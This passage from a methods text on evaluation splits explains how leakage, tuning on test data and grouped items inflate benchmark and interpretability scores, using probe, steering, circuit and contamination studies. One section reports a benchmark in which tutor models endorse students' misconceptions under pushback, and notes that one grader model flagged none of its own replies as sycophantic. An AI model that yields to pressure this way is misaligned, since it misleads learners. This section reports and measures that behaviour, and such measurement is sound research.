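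The second set of puzzles also shows that, when every family stays whole, a conclusion can depend on an arbitrary detail of the software. Adding the activations to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with an interval that just included zero. During tuning, the software divided the puzzles into groups in an order that depended on how the computer broke ties. Kirin tried 31 random orders. The gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

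### Neighbouring positions in one text

The related items can also be positions in a single long text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models sequences of letters from 40 random processes. Each process has a hidden state that changes at random and affects which letter comes next. The belief state is the set of probabilities for each hidden state, calculated from the letters alone. The researchers trained linear probes to read the belief state from the models' activations.

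For each sequence of 20,000 letters, the probe was trained on a random 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested on the other 4,000. R², the share of the variation in the belief state that the probe accounts for, was between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer across processes and models.

This is a row split in which every test position shares its sequence with 1,000 training positions. The number of those positions with nearly the same belief state matters more. The overlap formula applies here with *m* − 1 replaced by the number of such neighbours. With a training share of 0.2 and only the two adjacent positions close enough to help, 36% of test positions have a useful neighbour in training. If the belief state hardly changes within ten positions on either side, 99% do.

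Balcells and colleagues also tried two stricter splits, one that kept contiguous stretches of a sequence together and one that tested on sequences absent from training. R² was similar under all three splits, except for a process called Arch at high values of its parameter α. This is probably because the belief state changes slowly there, so a random split puts near-copies of the test positions into training. For the other processes, training on neighbouring positions seems to add little to what the probe can learn from the rest of the sequence.

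The probe's capacity doesn't explain this. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, has 4,096 activations per position, more than the 1,000 training positions, so a linear probe can generally fit any set of training values exactly, including those for each of the 40 processes.

The paper's two main controls could not have revealed the problem with Arch. In one, the researchers shuffled the belief states among positions, and in the other they replaced them with random ones. R² was very low in both. But shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbours, so a probe that depended entirely on neighbours would fail this control too. A more informative control would pair the activations from one sequence with the belief states from another sequence of the same process. These belief states would change as slowly as the real ones but have no connection to the text, so any R² well above zero under the random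 split would come from the neighbours.

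## Building families when items share several things: steering and bias-probe studies

Attempts at the same maths problem belong in one family. In many benchmarks, however, an item shares its subject with some items and its wording with others, so the researcher has to decide whether the split should group items by subject, wording, or both.

### Three keys in a steering study

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked whether steering pushes a model towards a meaning or only towards the letter of a multiple-choice option. (This isn't the *RAPTOR* paper, whose first author is also called Gao.) Their main data come from NormBank, a collection of judgements about behaviour in particular settings. Cooking food on a boat, for instance, is "taboo" for an engineer and "expected" for a chef. These two scenarios are the endpoints of one pair. The steering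 direction is the difference in activations between the two endpoints, averaged over up to 2,048 training pairs.

A key is a property that makes two items related when they have the same value for it. The strict split in this study uses three keys.

| Key | What it keeps out of the test set |
|---|---|
| Pair identifier | A pair that helped to build the direction |
| Setting and behaviour | Other pairs about cooking food on a boat |
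| Endpoint | The chef on the boat, matched with a different scenario |

The same endpoint can appear in several pairs because the study compares taboo with normal, taboo with expected, and normal with expected. The 75,868 training pairs contain 151,736 endpoints in total, but only 105,487 are distinct, so each endpoint appears in 1.44 pairs on average.

Gao and colleagues assign each combination of setting and behaviour to only one part of the data, with 10,620 in training, 1,328 in validation and 1,302 in testing. They then check all three keys and find no overlap between the parts. Each endpoint has a setting and a behaviour, so keeping each combination in one part should already keep endpoints from overlapping. A separate check still makes sense because it would catch a scenario that was split across two combinations by a spelling difference.

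Three other analyses use a looser split that separates items only by pair identifier. In two of them, the model answers with the label itself or a made-up codeword instead of a letter. The third tests whether steering makes the model better at distinguishing the two endpoints of a pair.

The choice of split hardly changed the results. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the effect had the same sign under both splits, and its interval either included zero under both or excluded it under both. The estimates differed between splits by 0.045 on average and 0.150 at most.

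The looser split made leakage possible. If the researchers drew 6,144 training pairs (2,048 for each comparison) at random from the roughly 95,000 available, a test pair in a group of average size would have about a one in three chance of sharing its group with a training pair. The leak probably had so little effect here because each training pair contributes only 1/2,048 of an average, and an average can't adjust to individual rows the way a probe with thousands of weights can.

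### The answer list that every item shared

Every training prompt lists the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A test prompt with the same list therefore overlaps with every training prompt, however carefully the researchers separate the scenarios.

With the shared list, steering moved the models towards the target answer by 4.63, on a scale that compares the log-probabilities of two options and subtracts the effect of random directions. Gao and colleagues then reassigned the letters in the test prompts but kept the same steering direction. The effect measured by meaning was now between −0.97 and 2.18, depending on the assignment. It was still between 3.00 and 4.13 when measured by the original letters, so much of the apparent push towards "expected" was towards the letter "C".

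This result is an average over four models, and it has exceptions. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and the set of letters, one model (Qwen) followed meaning more than letters. On a different dataset of social judgements, the models followed meaning more than letters on average.

Separating the scenarios more strictly changed one of the 18 comparisons, but using a different answer list changed the main conclusion. Finding no overlap on three keys doesn't show whether there is overlap on a fourth key that nobody listed.

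### Marker words in a bias-probe study

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) train probes to detect which demographic group a sentence mentions. They build 340 context cells, each combining one sentence frame, such as "The ... works as a ...", with one profession, trait or activity. Each cell gets two sentences that differ only in a marker, such as "man" and "woman". For each of four dimensions (gender, race, religion and age), they rotate eight such marker pairs across the cells.

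The probes are tested by five-fold cross-validation: the cells are divided into five folds, and each fold serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the other four. Both sentences of a pair stay together, and no cell crosses from training to test. But a cell is a combination, and its ingredients recur elsewhere:

- Each marker pair occurs in 42 or 43 cells, so the training data will practically always contain it.
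- Each frame occurs in 20 or 44 cells, with the same result.
- Each profession occurs in five cells. With random folds of 68 cells, 99.9% of test cells about a profession have that profession in the training data, in another frame.

The split therefore supports a claim about new combinations of familiar words. When every sentence contains a marker, the probes reach an AUROC of 1.000 for all six models and all four dimensions. For gender, a probe could reach that score by recognising 16 words. Hai and Li accept this and conclude only that the activations contain information about surface markers.

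To claim that a probe detects gender in general, one would have to train it without some markers, such as "uncle" and "aunt", and then test it on them. These sentences don't allow such a test for the other dimensions, because every race marker contains "White" or "Black", every religion marker contains "Christian" or "Muslim", and every age marker contains "young" or "elderly".

Hai and Li also ran random folds on the same data, and the AUROC rose by at most 0.011. They recommend this gap as an easy way to measure leakage, but it only detects leakage through the keys that the grouped folds block. The marker words appear in both the training and test data under either kind of fold, so the gap would stay small even if the probe relied only on those words.

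The recurring professions cause a more serious problem in a side experiment, which uses 160 sentences without markers about 16 professions, labelled by whether men or women dominate the profession. Probes trained on these sentences score 1.000 in every model, and Hai and Li conclude that the activations fully encode occupational stereotypes. If they grouped these folds by context cell, as elsewhere in the paper, nearly every test sentence was about a profession that also appeared in the training data with the same label. A probe could memorise the labels of 16 professions, and it would probably do about as well if those labels were random. All sentences about a profession should have been in the same fold.

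Their other result on stereotypes avoids this leak. They trained a gender probe only on sentences with markers, in which each profession appeared equally often with both genders. The probe scored between 0.688 and 0.873 on the 160 sentences. But the reported p-values, all below 0.00003, match a calculation that treats those 160 sentences as independent. If the ten sentences about a profession always rank together, there are only 16 observations, and the p-value for the lowest score is about 0.1.

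### From keys to families

The claim determines which things must be new in the test, and so which keys count. The rest is mechanical.

1. List the keys. The usual candidates are the source fact, the template, the entities an item mentions and, for a paraphrase or altered copy, the item it came from (its parent).
2. Record each item's values for these keys when writing or generating the item. An item can have several values for one key, such as two towns. If a value is missing, leave it out, because a blank that counts as a value links all the items that have it.
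3. Link any two items that share a value.
4. Find the connected components. Start with one item, add everything linked to it, then everything linked to those items, and continue until nothing new turns up. That set is a family. Repeat with the remaining items.
5. Sort the families into strata, which are the types of item that both training and test must cover, and assign whole families at random within each stratum.
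6. Have the code collect the values of every key on each side of the split and stop with an error if any value appears on both.

Step 4 has to follow chains of links as well as direct links, because dividing a component always separates at least one directly linked pair. If two items in a component end up on opposite sides, then somewhere along the chain connecting them, two directly linked items must also be on opposite sides.

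Chains can make families surprisingly large. Take five items about invented places and people:

- A: The town of Hallinmere opened its first public library in 1931.
- B: Hallinmere's first public library opened in 1931.
- C: Ada Crewe was mayor of Hallinmere.
- D: Ada Crewe was born in Dunmarrow.
- E: Dunmarrow has a stone bridge.

If the source fact is the only key, there are four families, because only A and B share a fact. If entities count too, C joins A and B through Hallinmere, D joins them through Ada Crewe, and E joins D through Dunmarrow. All five items are then in one family, even though A and E share no entity. Deleting D would leave two families, one with A, B and C and the other with only E. When a few items hold a huge family together, dropping them may do less harm than giving up the split.

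Step 5 needs care when there are few families. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, split 400 questions for a data-analysis agent so that all variants of a template stayed together. The 16 ambiguous questions in the test set came from just two families, both about online shopping and using concepts that the database leaves undefined. Every family with the other kind of ambiguity, a term with two defined meanings, went to development and validation, so the test never exercised the agent's main method for handling ambiguity.

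This kind of bad luck is common. If there are four families of each kind and two of the eight go to the test set at random, the chance that both are the same kind is 3/7, or 43%. The "ambiguous" stratum was too broad, and splitting it by kind would have prevented the problem, provided each new stratum had enough families to divide.

### Phrases inside other phrases

Step 3 assumes that related items have identical values, but this can fail when the values are pieces of text. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a corpus for judging how urgently patients need care from what they write in Kinyarwanda. The project is about text classification rather than interpretability, but its items have the same structure as those in many probe datasets. A program wraps 165 phrases in greetings, time expressions and closing lines to make 330,000 rows.

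Grouping items by phrase requires more than matching identical phrases, because one phrase may contain another, as "I have a fever and a rash" contains "I have a fever". A model trained on the longer phrase has seen all the text of the shorter one. Bayizere therefore links two phrases if one contains the other, or contains all its parts in the same order with something in between, and puts phrases connected by a chain of links in the same family. The gender markers in the bias study can overlap in a similar way. For example, "grandfather" contains "father", so training on one and testing on the other is a weaker test than using a new word.

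Comparing text can also miss a relation that is obvious to the author. The corpus has first-person and third-person versions of a complaint about fever and a rash. They share four of their ten distinct words, a similarity of 0.40, while the near-duplicate check requires 0.85. They are in the same group only because the author recorded that both express the same concept.

A record of the parent is more reliable still when someone writes items from a list. For English, French and Kiswahili, the author wrote sentences from 2,400 cues, of which 100 were accidental repeats. In each language, 96 or 97 of the repeats produced exactly the same sentence as before. Removing identical sentences would miss the other three or four, but grouping sentences by cue would catch all 100.

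Good keys don't help if the code attaches them to the wrong rows. Bayizere found three bugs in the program that traced rows back to their phrases. One was mismatched capital letters, and another left a double space where the program had deleted a placeholder. In the largest, the generator removed a phrase's final full stop before adding a time expression, so a phrase stored with its full stop never matched its own rows. Of the 100 phrases written by then, 57 ended in punctuation. Some of their rows matched a shorter phrase with the same beginning, which put them in the wrong group.

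None of these bugs raised an error, and rows without a phrase dropped out of the leakage analysis. An overlap check on such data can report zero overlap because it skips the rows that overlap. The generator should write the phrase's identifier into each row, so that nobody has to recover it from the text, and the check should fail if any row lacks one.

The check in step 6 should stop the program because people overlook recorded numbers. In the first version of this corpus, one evaluation split was built entirely on phrases that were also in training. The pipeline recorded this overlap from the start, but people read only two other fields, both of which were zero.

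### Near-duplicates without a shared key

Benchmarks assembled from several sources often have no record of which items are related. Researchers can look for related items by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Texts with similar content should have a high cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their embeddings point in the same direction.

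In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method to search for benchmark questions in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. The usual filters look for shared word sequences, so they miss reworded questions. For two programming benchmarks, the researchers took matches from the most similar 0.1% and had a language model judge whether each pair was equivalent. They found such semantic duplicates for 78% of CodeForces problems.

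Similarity alone didn't identify duplicates, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset may be useless on another. Even within the top 0.1%, duplicates were much more common among the very closest matches. For a benchmark of logic puzzles, many of the closest matches were puzzles of the same type but a different complexity. For a set of murder mysteries, the highest similarity was only about 0.40, and inspection found no duplicates.

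A cut-off that is too strict misses paraphrases, so the leak remains. A cut-off that is too loose links unrelated items, which is much worse when families are built as connected components, because a single wrong link merges two whole families.

The invented benchmark of 200 facts in five versions each has 497,500 pairs of items from different facts. Suppose a similarity rule wrongly links 200 of these pairs, about one in 2,500, and the wrong links fall at random. Each fact then has two wrong links on average. By a standard result about random networks, the share *S* of facts in the largest family satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−2*S*), so that family would contain about 80% of the facts. With 50 wrong links, the families would stay small. A very large family starts to form at around 100 wrong links, or an average of one per fact, so loosening the cut-off slightly can make the families unusable.

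It's safer to use similarity to suggest links and have a person or a language model confirm them. The researcher can also try several similarity cut-offs and report the size of the largest family and the probe's score at each. If the score stops falling well before the families merge, the remaining near-duplicates probably don't inflate it much.

Not every close match causes leakage. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on semantic duplicates, its score on some benchmarks rose as much as with exact duplicates, but texts that only had similar embeddings had no effect. A probe may respond differently from a language model in training, because texts with similar embeddings may also have similar activations.

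### When every item is linked

Even when every link is genuine, the links can join all the items into one family. For example, a dataset with one item for every combination of 40 subjects and 10 templates has 400 items. Each item shares its subject with 9 others and its template with 39. Any two items are at most two links apart, so the whole grid is one connected component.

If the claim is only about new subjects, the template is not a key, and the grid has 40 families. For a claim about new subjects in new templates, the researcher has to hold out some of each and set aside the items that are new in only one respect. Holding out 8 subjects and 2 templates divides the grid like this:

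| | 8 familiar templates | 2 new templates |
|---|---|---|
| 32 familiar subjects | 256 items, for training | 64 items |
| 8 new subjects | 64 items | 16 items, the main test |

The 128 items that are new in one respect can't go into training, because each has a held-out subject or template. They can still serve as two extra tests. If a probe does well on new subjects in familiar templates but badly on familiar subjects in new templates, the probe depends on the wording.

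Holding out 20% of the subjects and 20% of the templates puts only 4% of the items in the main test. For the main test to have 20% of the items, about 45% of each would have to be held out, which leaves about 31% of the items for training.

Rotating the held-out parts uses the data better. A researcher can divide the subjects into five blocks of 8 and the templates into five blocks of 2, then train a separate probe for each of the 25 combinations, holding out that combination's subjects and templates. Each probe trains on 256 items, and each of the 400 items is tested exactly once, by a probe trained on neither its subject nor its template. Rotation doesn't add subjects or templates, so a claim about new templates still rests on 10 of them, compared with 2 without rotation.

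Adding a third crossed key quickly reduces the usable data. The profession sentences in the bias study combine 44 professions, 5 frames and 8 marker pairs, but each of the 220 profession-frame combinations has only one of the marker pairs. Holding out 9 professions, 1 frame and 2 marker pairs would leave about 105 sentence pairs for training and about two in which the profession, frame and marker pair are all new.

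The steering study avoids this shortage because the researchers can pair any scenario with any answer list. They build the direction with one list and test it on new scenarios with all the other lists, so every test item has both a new scenario and a new list, and none has to be set aside. When a program generates the templates, writing new ones for the test is easier than holding out old ones.

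## Keeping tuning and final test apart: MIB and a sycophancy benchmark

A researcher can keep each item family entirely in the training set or the test set and still report an inflated score. Besides fitting a probe, the researcher usually has to choose the layer, the threshold above which a sentence counts as true, the strength of a steering direction or the rule for grading an answer. If they make these choices by comparing test scores, the test families influence the result even though they aren't in the training data.

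Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe at any of them would classify 75% of new facts correctly. With the 40 test facts of the Hallinmere benchmark, each layer's score has a standard error of nearly 7 points. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would overstate the probe's accuracy by about 14 points on average. Scores from different layers tend to rise and fall together, though. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the overstatement is about 6 points, so a researcher who reports the best layer's score would still report about 81% on average instead of 75%.

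### Four sets of data in MIB

The MIB benchmark for circuits has separate data for these choices. Methods find circuits on a training set, and users tune them on a validation set. A public test set is for quick trials of new methods. Nobody outside the project sees the private test set, so users upload their circuits and a leaderboard shows the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition on this benchmark and give the size of each set:

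| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colours of objects | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| Facts about cities | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | none |

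Only the name-picking task is documented as keeping families separate. Mueller and colleagues split its sentence templates, names, objects and places into four non-overlapping groups, one for each set. The public test sentences are therefore as new to a circuit as the private ones. But there are only 43 templates, apparently for all four sets, so the 1,000 private sentences would come from about 11 templates.

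Mueller and colleagues describe no such rule for arithmetic, where each pair of numbers appears in six wordings, or for related colour or science questions. If they split the arithmetic data by row, practically every addition question in the test set would have another wording of the same sum in the training set. The set sizes hint that they kept families together, since 4,920 and 2,484 are both multiples of six, although 34,400 is not. Anyone can check this in the public files. Such overlap would probably do less harm here than with a probe, because most circuit methods average the importance of a connection over many questions and can't adjust to a single one.

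### What remained of a tuned improvement

One competition entry's validation and public test scores show how much a tuned improvement can shrink. Circuit methods usually score every connection in the model and then select some of them. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) changed the selection by recomputing the scores on ten resamples of the training data and dropping connections whose effect was not reliably positive or negative. They also replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds one connection at a time, with integer linear programming, which searches for the best set as a whole.

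They chose this combination on the validation sets. The measure is CPR, the average faithfulness of circuits across all sizes, where higher is better. These are the gains over greedy selection, calculated from their scores:

| Task and model | Gain on validation | Gain on public test |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.247 | 0.016 |
| Names, Qwen | 0.334 | 0.243 |
| Names, Gemma | 0.000 | −0.164 |
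| Colours, Qwen | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Colours, Gemma | 0.104 | 0.038 |
| Easy science, Gemma | 0.088 | −0.019 |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.024 |

About five sixths of the average gain disappeared. The new names and templates in the name-picking task could explain part of the drop, but the gain fell just as steeply on the other three rows, from 0.100 to 0.017. The most likely cause there is choosing the best of several options on the validation data, although with 50 colour questions in each set, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

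They tuned more finely for the benchmark's other measure, CMD. CMD is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and that of the full model, so lower is better. For each task and model, they picked one of nine values for the minimum share of connections with a positive effect. On the colour questions with Gemma, tuning lowered CMD from 0.123 to 0.105 on validation but raised it from 0.088 to 0.091 on the public test.

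### Public and private scores

If researchers had overfitted to the public test set, private scores should be lower than public ones. In the name-picking task, private scores mostly aren't lower. The strongest baseline in MIB, a fast method called EAP-IG-inputs, has public CPR scores of 1.85, 1.63, 3.20 and 2.08 on the four models and private scores of 1.89, 1.73, 3.03 and 2.04. These similar scores don't show that a circuit works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar names, because neither test set contains familiar names.

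The hard science questions are the exception. With Llama, the same baseline's CPR falls from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, barely above the 0.25 of a random circuit. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the method has very little to tune and its CMD is 0.22 on both sets. CPR and CMD use circuits built in different ways, so CPR could fall while CMD stays the same, but an error in one of the CPR runs seems more likely than a real drop.

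Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), also in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, submitted an entry that averages the connection scores of four methods. They tuned it on validation data, and its average CPR was 1.76 on the public sets and 1.83 on the private ones. The public comparison with the baseline is less certain, because they couldn't reproduce the baseline scores exactly.

Mixing public and private scores can make a method appear to beat a baseline when it doesn't. The tables of private scores in Arad and colleagues list the baselines with values from MIB's public tables, while the ensemble scores match the private ones. On the name-picking task, the entry by Nikankin and colleagues therefore appears to lead EAP-IG-inputs by 0.04 on GPT-2 and 0.08 on Qwen. When compared with the baseline's private scores, the entry ties on GPT-2 and trails by 0.02 on Qwen. The same correction reduces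 the lead of Mondorf and colleagues from 0.29 to 0.24.

### Using a test set again and again

A public test set for quick trials becomes a validation set once someone uses it to choose which variants of a method to keep. If 20 variants are each right 75% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best one will score on average about 5 points too high on 50 independent questions, and about 1 point too high on 1,000. MIB's colour task has fewer independent questions than its name-picking task, so it is much easier to overfit.

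A private test set stops people from fitting a method to its items, but if the leaderboard scores every upload, they can still submit 20 variants and publish the best. Limiting the number of submissions and reporting how many there were both help.

Removing the choice is even better. CPR averages over circuit sizes, so nobody has to pick one. MIB's second leaderboard, for methods that locate a single variable inside a model, averages over layers for the same reason. The published tables also give each method's score at its best layer, which hides differences between methods. On the colour questions with Qwen, six methods for locating the position of the right answer all reach 99% or 100% at their best layer, while their averages over layers range from 49% to 81%.

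### A scoring rule tuned on separate families

A grading rule can be overfitted too. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether language models acting as tutors stop correcting a student who pushes back. Sycophancy here means endorsing a mistake under such pressure. The test measures behaviour rather than activations, but its split is a good example for interpretability studies to follow.

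A trap family consists of one misconception and an advanced-sounding argument for it. Each family has nine dialogues, which combine three levels of student confidence with three kinds of pressure: technical jargon, an appeal to an authority such as class notes, or a plea not to be told they are wrong. Each of the six subjects has 18 families for development and 42 for testing, or 972 and 2,268 dialogues in total. Kasneci and Kasneci use the development families to calibrate and to refine the grading rubric, and the test families for the reported results. If they had split individual dialogues at random in the same proportions, 94% of test dialogues would have shared a family with a development dialogue.

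Both sets draw the student's pressure phrases from the same fixed lists, so the split can test whether a result holds for new misconceptions, but not whether it holds for new ways of applying pressure.

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 both acted as tutors and graded the replies. On the test set, GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude marked 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci settled all 530 disagreements between the graders by hand and judged 520 of the replies sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the graders agreed and found ten sycophantic ones that both had passed. If that rate holds for the roughly 4,000 agreed replies, about 23% of replies overall are sycophantic, compared with the reported 14.1%.

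It would have been better to do this check on the development families, where a faulty rubric can still be changed without compromising the final test. Rewriting the rubric now in response to these findings would use the 252 test families for calibration, so the new rubric would need new families for its test.

### An order of work

For a study that also needs a pilot, the same principle leads to four cohorts, or groups of families, and a fixed order:

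1. Build the families and don't change them afterwards.
2. Assign whole families at random to a fitting, a calibration, a pilot and a final cohort.
3. Fit the method on the first cohort, and choose layers, thresholds, intervention strengths and scoring rules on the second.
4. Run the tuned method on the pilot cohort to estimate the variance, and use it to set the number of final families. If the final cohort has too few, write more before anyone sees its results.
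5. Freeze the code, the exclusion rules and the analysis in a dated copy that other people can check.
6. Open the final cohort, run the analysis once and report the result.

The final analysis excludes the pilot families unless the plan included them from the start. A crash before any scores appear is harmless, but if someone finds a bug after seeing the scores, they should report the results from before and after the fix.

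Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) follow much of this order in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, a study of robot-control models. They trained probes to estimate quantities such as how far a drawer is open. For each of two tasks, they used 24 scenes for training, 8 for development and 12 for confirmation. They fixed the main comparisons and tests before accessing the confirmation data, labelled later analyses as post hoc, and didn't add development scenes to the confirmatory sample. Each scene has 24 controlled images, from four robot positions and six drawer positions, but counts as one observation.

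On ordinary recordings, the drawer probe for one model was off by 5.6 mm on average. But when the drawer moved and the robot stayed still, the probe's estimate changed by just 18% of the true distance. The average change was too small in all 12 scenes, for both tasks and both models.

Freezing the exclusion rules can also leave a researcher with no result. In a follow-up with a mug, Kim and colleagues required at least 32 scenes that were physically valid and sufficiently covered by the training data. Of 64 scenes, 43 met the first condition, 5 met the second and none met both, so they reported that they couldn't estimate the effect. If they had been free to relax the conditions after seeing results, they could have kept changing them until a result looked good.

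### When one family is in two cohorts

Suppose the overlap check fails, and the family about the Hallinmere library ends up in two cohorts. Three true sentences are in the calibration cohort, while the fourth and the false negation are in the final cohort. The probe gives the true sentences scores of about 0.47 and the negation 0.30. The researcher has to choose between a threshold of 0.50 and one of 0.45, and these are the numbers of correct answers:

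| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, 95 items on other facts | 71 | 69 |
| Calibration, 3 Hallinmere items | 0 | 3 |
| Final, 195 items on other facts | 146 | 142 |
| Final, 2 Hallinmere items | 1 | 2 |

Including Hallinmere changes the winning threshold from 0.50 (71 to 69) to 0.45 (72 to 71). In the final cohort, the 0.45 threshold gets 144 of 197 items right, or 73.1%. On facts not used to choose the threshold, it gets 72.8% right.

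The threshold of 0.45 is the worse choice for new facts, but the leak didn't cause this. Calibration data can lead to a poor threshold by chance, and a clean final cohort will show how much that lowers the score. The leak makes the drop look smaller, because the final cohort includes two items that resemble the ones that determined the threshold. With one shared family the distortion is only 0.3 points, and two items could never move the score by more than about one point. If half the final families also had versions in the calibration cohort, the chosen threshold would have an advantage on many more of the final items.

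If someone notices the problem before seeing any scores, they can fix it by dropping the Hallinmere items from the final cohort. Hallinmere then becomes an ordinary calibration family.

### One cohort for calibration and pilot

Tuning a method and estimating its variance on the same cohort saves item families, which take work to produce, but it can make the final study too small. It can't bias the final result, because neither step uses the final cohort.

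Tuning favours settings that happen to suit the calibration families, and scores closer to 100% vary less. Suppose a probe gets either all versions of a fact right or all of them wrong. After tuning, it gets 90% of the calibration facts right but only 80% of new ones. The variance between facts is then 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for the calibration facts and 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) for new ones. The number of families a study needs is proportional to this variance, so a study planned using 0.09 would include only 56% of the families it needs. If it was designed to test the probe's accuracy against a fixed target with 80% power, its actual power would be about 56%.

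A pilot should also include failures at their natural rate. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, study how often one language model misreads a task from another. Because failures are rare, they allow extra failures only in data for training or analysis, and calibrate and test at the natural rate. If 4% of cases fail, the variance is about 0.04, but if half the cases in a pilot are failures, it is 0.25, which would greatly exaggerate the number of families needed.

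Using the same cohort for tuning and measuring variance is reasonable when researchers compare only a few settings on many families, or when an earlier study has already fixed the settings. Otherwise, they can divide the cohort in two, tune on one half and measure the variance on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Every family then contributes to both tasks, but neither variance estimate uses the families on which its settings were tuned.

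### Too few families for four cohorts

MIB's colour task has only 260 questions, and many interpretability datasets have fewer independent sources than that. With 60 families, a researcher might use 24 for fitting, 12 for calibration, 8 for the pilot and 16 for the final test. Testing on 16 families instead of all 60 would almost double the standard error of the final score.

Nested cross-validation uses the families more efficiently. As in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, each group of 12 families serves once as the test set. The researcher runs an inner cross-validation on the other 48 to choose the layer and threshold, then fits the probe on all 48. Each probe is therefore tested only on families not used to fit or tune it.

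This is only a partial answer. The five rounds may choose five different layers, so the score describes the whole procedure of fitting and tuning rather than any single probe. The training families also overlap between rounds, so an interval based on the five scores would be too narrow, as it probably was for RAPTOR and xRFM. The inner round can also only repeat choices that a program makes. If a person rewrites a rubric after reading some answers, they carry what they learned into the next round.

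Nested cross-validation also leaves no unused families for a confirmatory study. Once the researcher has seen the result, all 60 families have influenced the researcher's next decisions, so any change to the method must be tested on new families. That may be acceptable for an exploratory study. For a confirmatory one, it's often better to shrink the other cohorts, either by using one cohort for both calibration and the pilot or by taking the choice of layer from earlier work. The 12 scenes in the robot study were enough for its main finding because the effect was large and had the same direction in every scene, but detecting a difference of a few points between two probes would require far more.

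## Standard errors when questions come in groups

Kim and colleagues counted each scene in the robot study as a single observation. Most benchmark papers instead report an average over items, and the standard error of that average has to account for the grouping. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for this standard error.

### Miller's formula

Miller's main example is reading comprehension, where several questions refer to one passage. A model that misreads the passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. The ordinary standard error, SE₀, ignores this. The clustered standard error adds a term for it:

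SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same family. A pair increases the sum if both scores are above average or both are below, and reduces it if one is above and the other below. If scores within a family are uncorrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out and the standard error is close to SE₀. If all the questions in a family always get the same score, the standard error is about what it would be with one question per family.

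Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

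On DROP, the 95% interval should be about 5.3 points wide, but the naive formula makes it 1.7. On RACE-H the correction hardly matters.

### The design effect

The ratio depends on the size of the families and on how closely scores within a family agree. Suppose there are *k* families of *m* items each, every score has variance σ², and any two scores in the same family have correlation *r*. This *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between families.

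1. The sum of the scores in one family has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Its variance is therefore *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].
2. The families are independent, so the variance of the total is *k* times as large.
3. The average is the total divided by *km*, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by (*km*)². This gives σ²/(*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

With independent items, the variance would be σ²/(*km*). Grouping multiplies this variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys. The standard error therefore grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

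For the 40 Hallinmere test facts in five versions each, an *r* of 0.5 gives a design effect of 3. This raises the standard error of a 75% score from 3.1 points to 5.3, so the 200 items give only as much precision as 67 independent ones. Writing ten versions of each fact would reduce the error to 5.1 points, while doubling the number of facts to 80 would reduce it to 3.75.

Miller's ratios imply an *r* of roughly 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Even a low *r* matters when families are large. The simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* used 250 families averaging 12 or 16 questions, and their ratios of 1.4 to 2.1 correspond to an *r* of only about 0.1 to 0.2. The naive standard error can therefore be half the correct one even when questions in a family are only weakly related.

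Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula against real results. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, ten variants from each of ten templates, and scored a small language model on them. The naive standard error was about 3.4 points. Using an *r* of 0.74, estimated on other questions, the formula gave 9.4 points, close to the scores' actual standard deviation of 9.2. Naive 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the typical *r* was only about 0.03, and scores on 40 tasks from two repositories varied only 1.25 times as much as scores on 40 random tasks.

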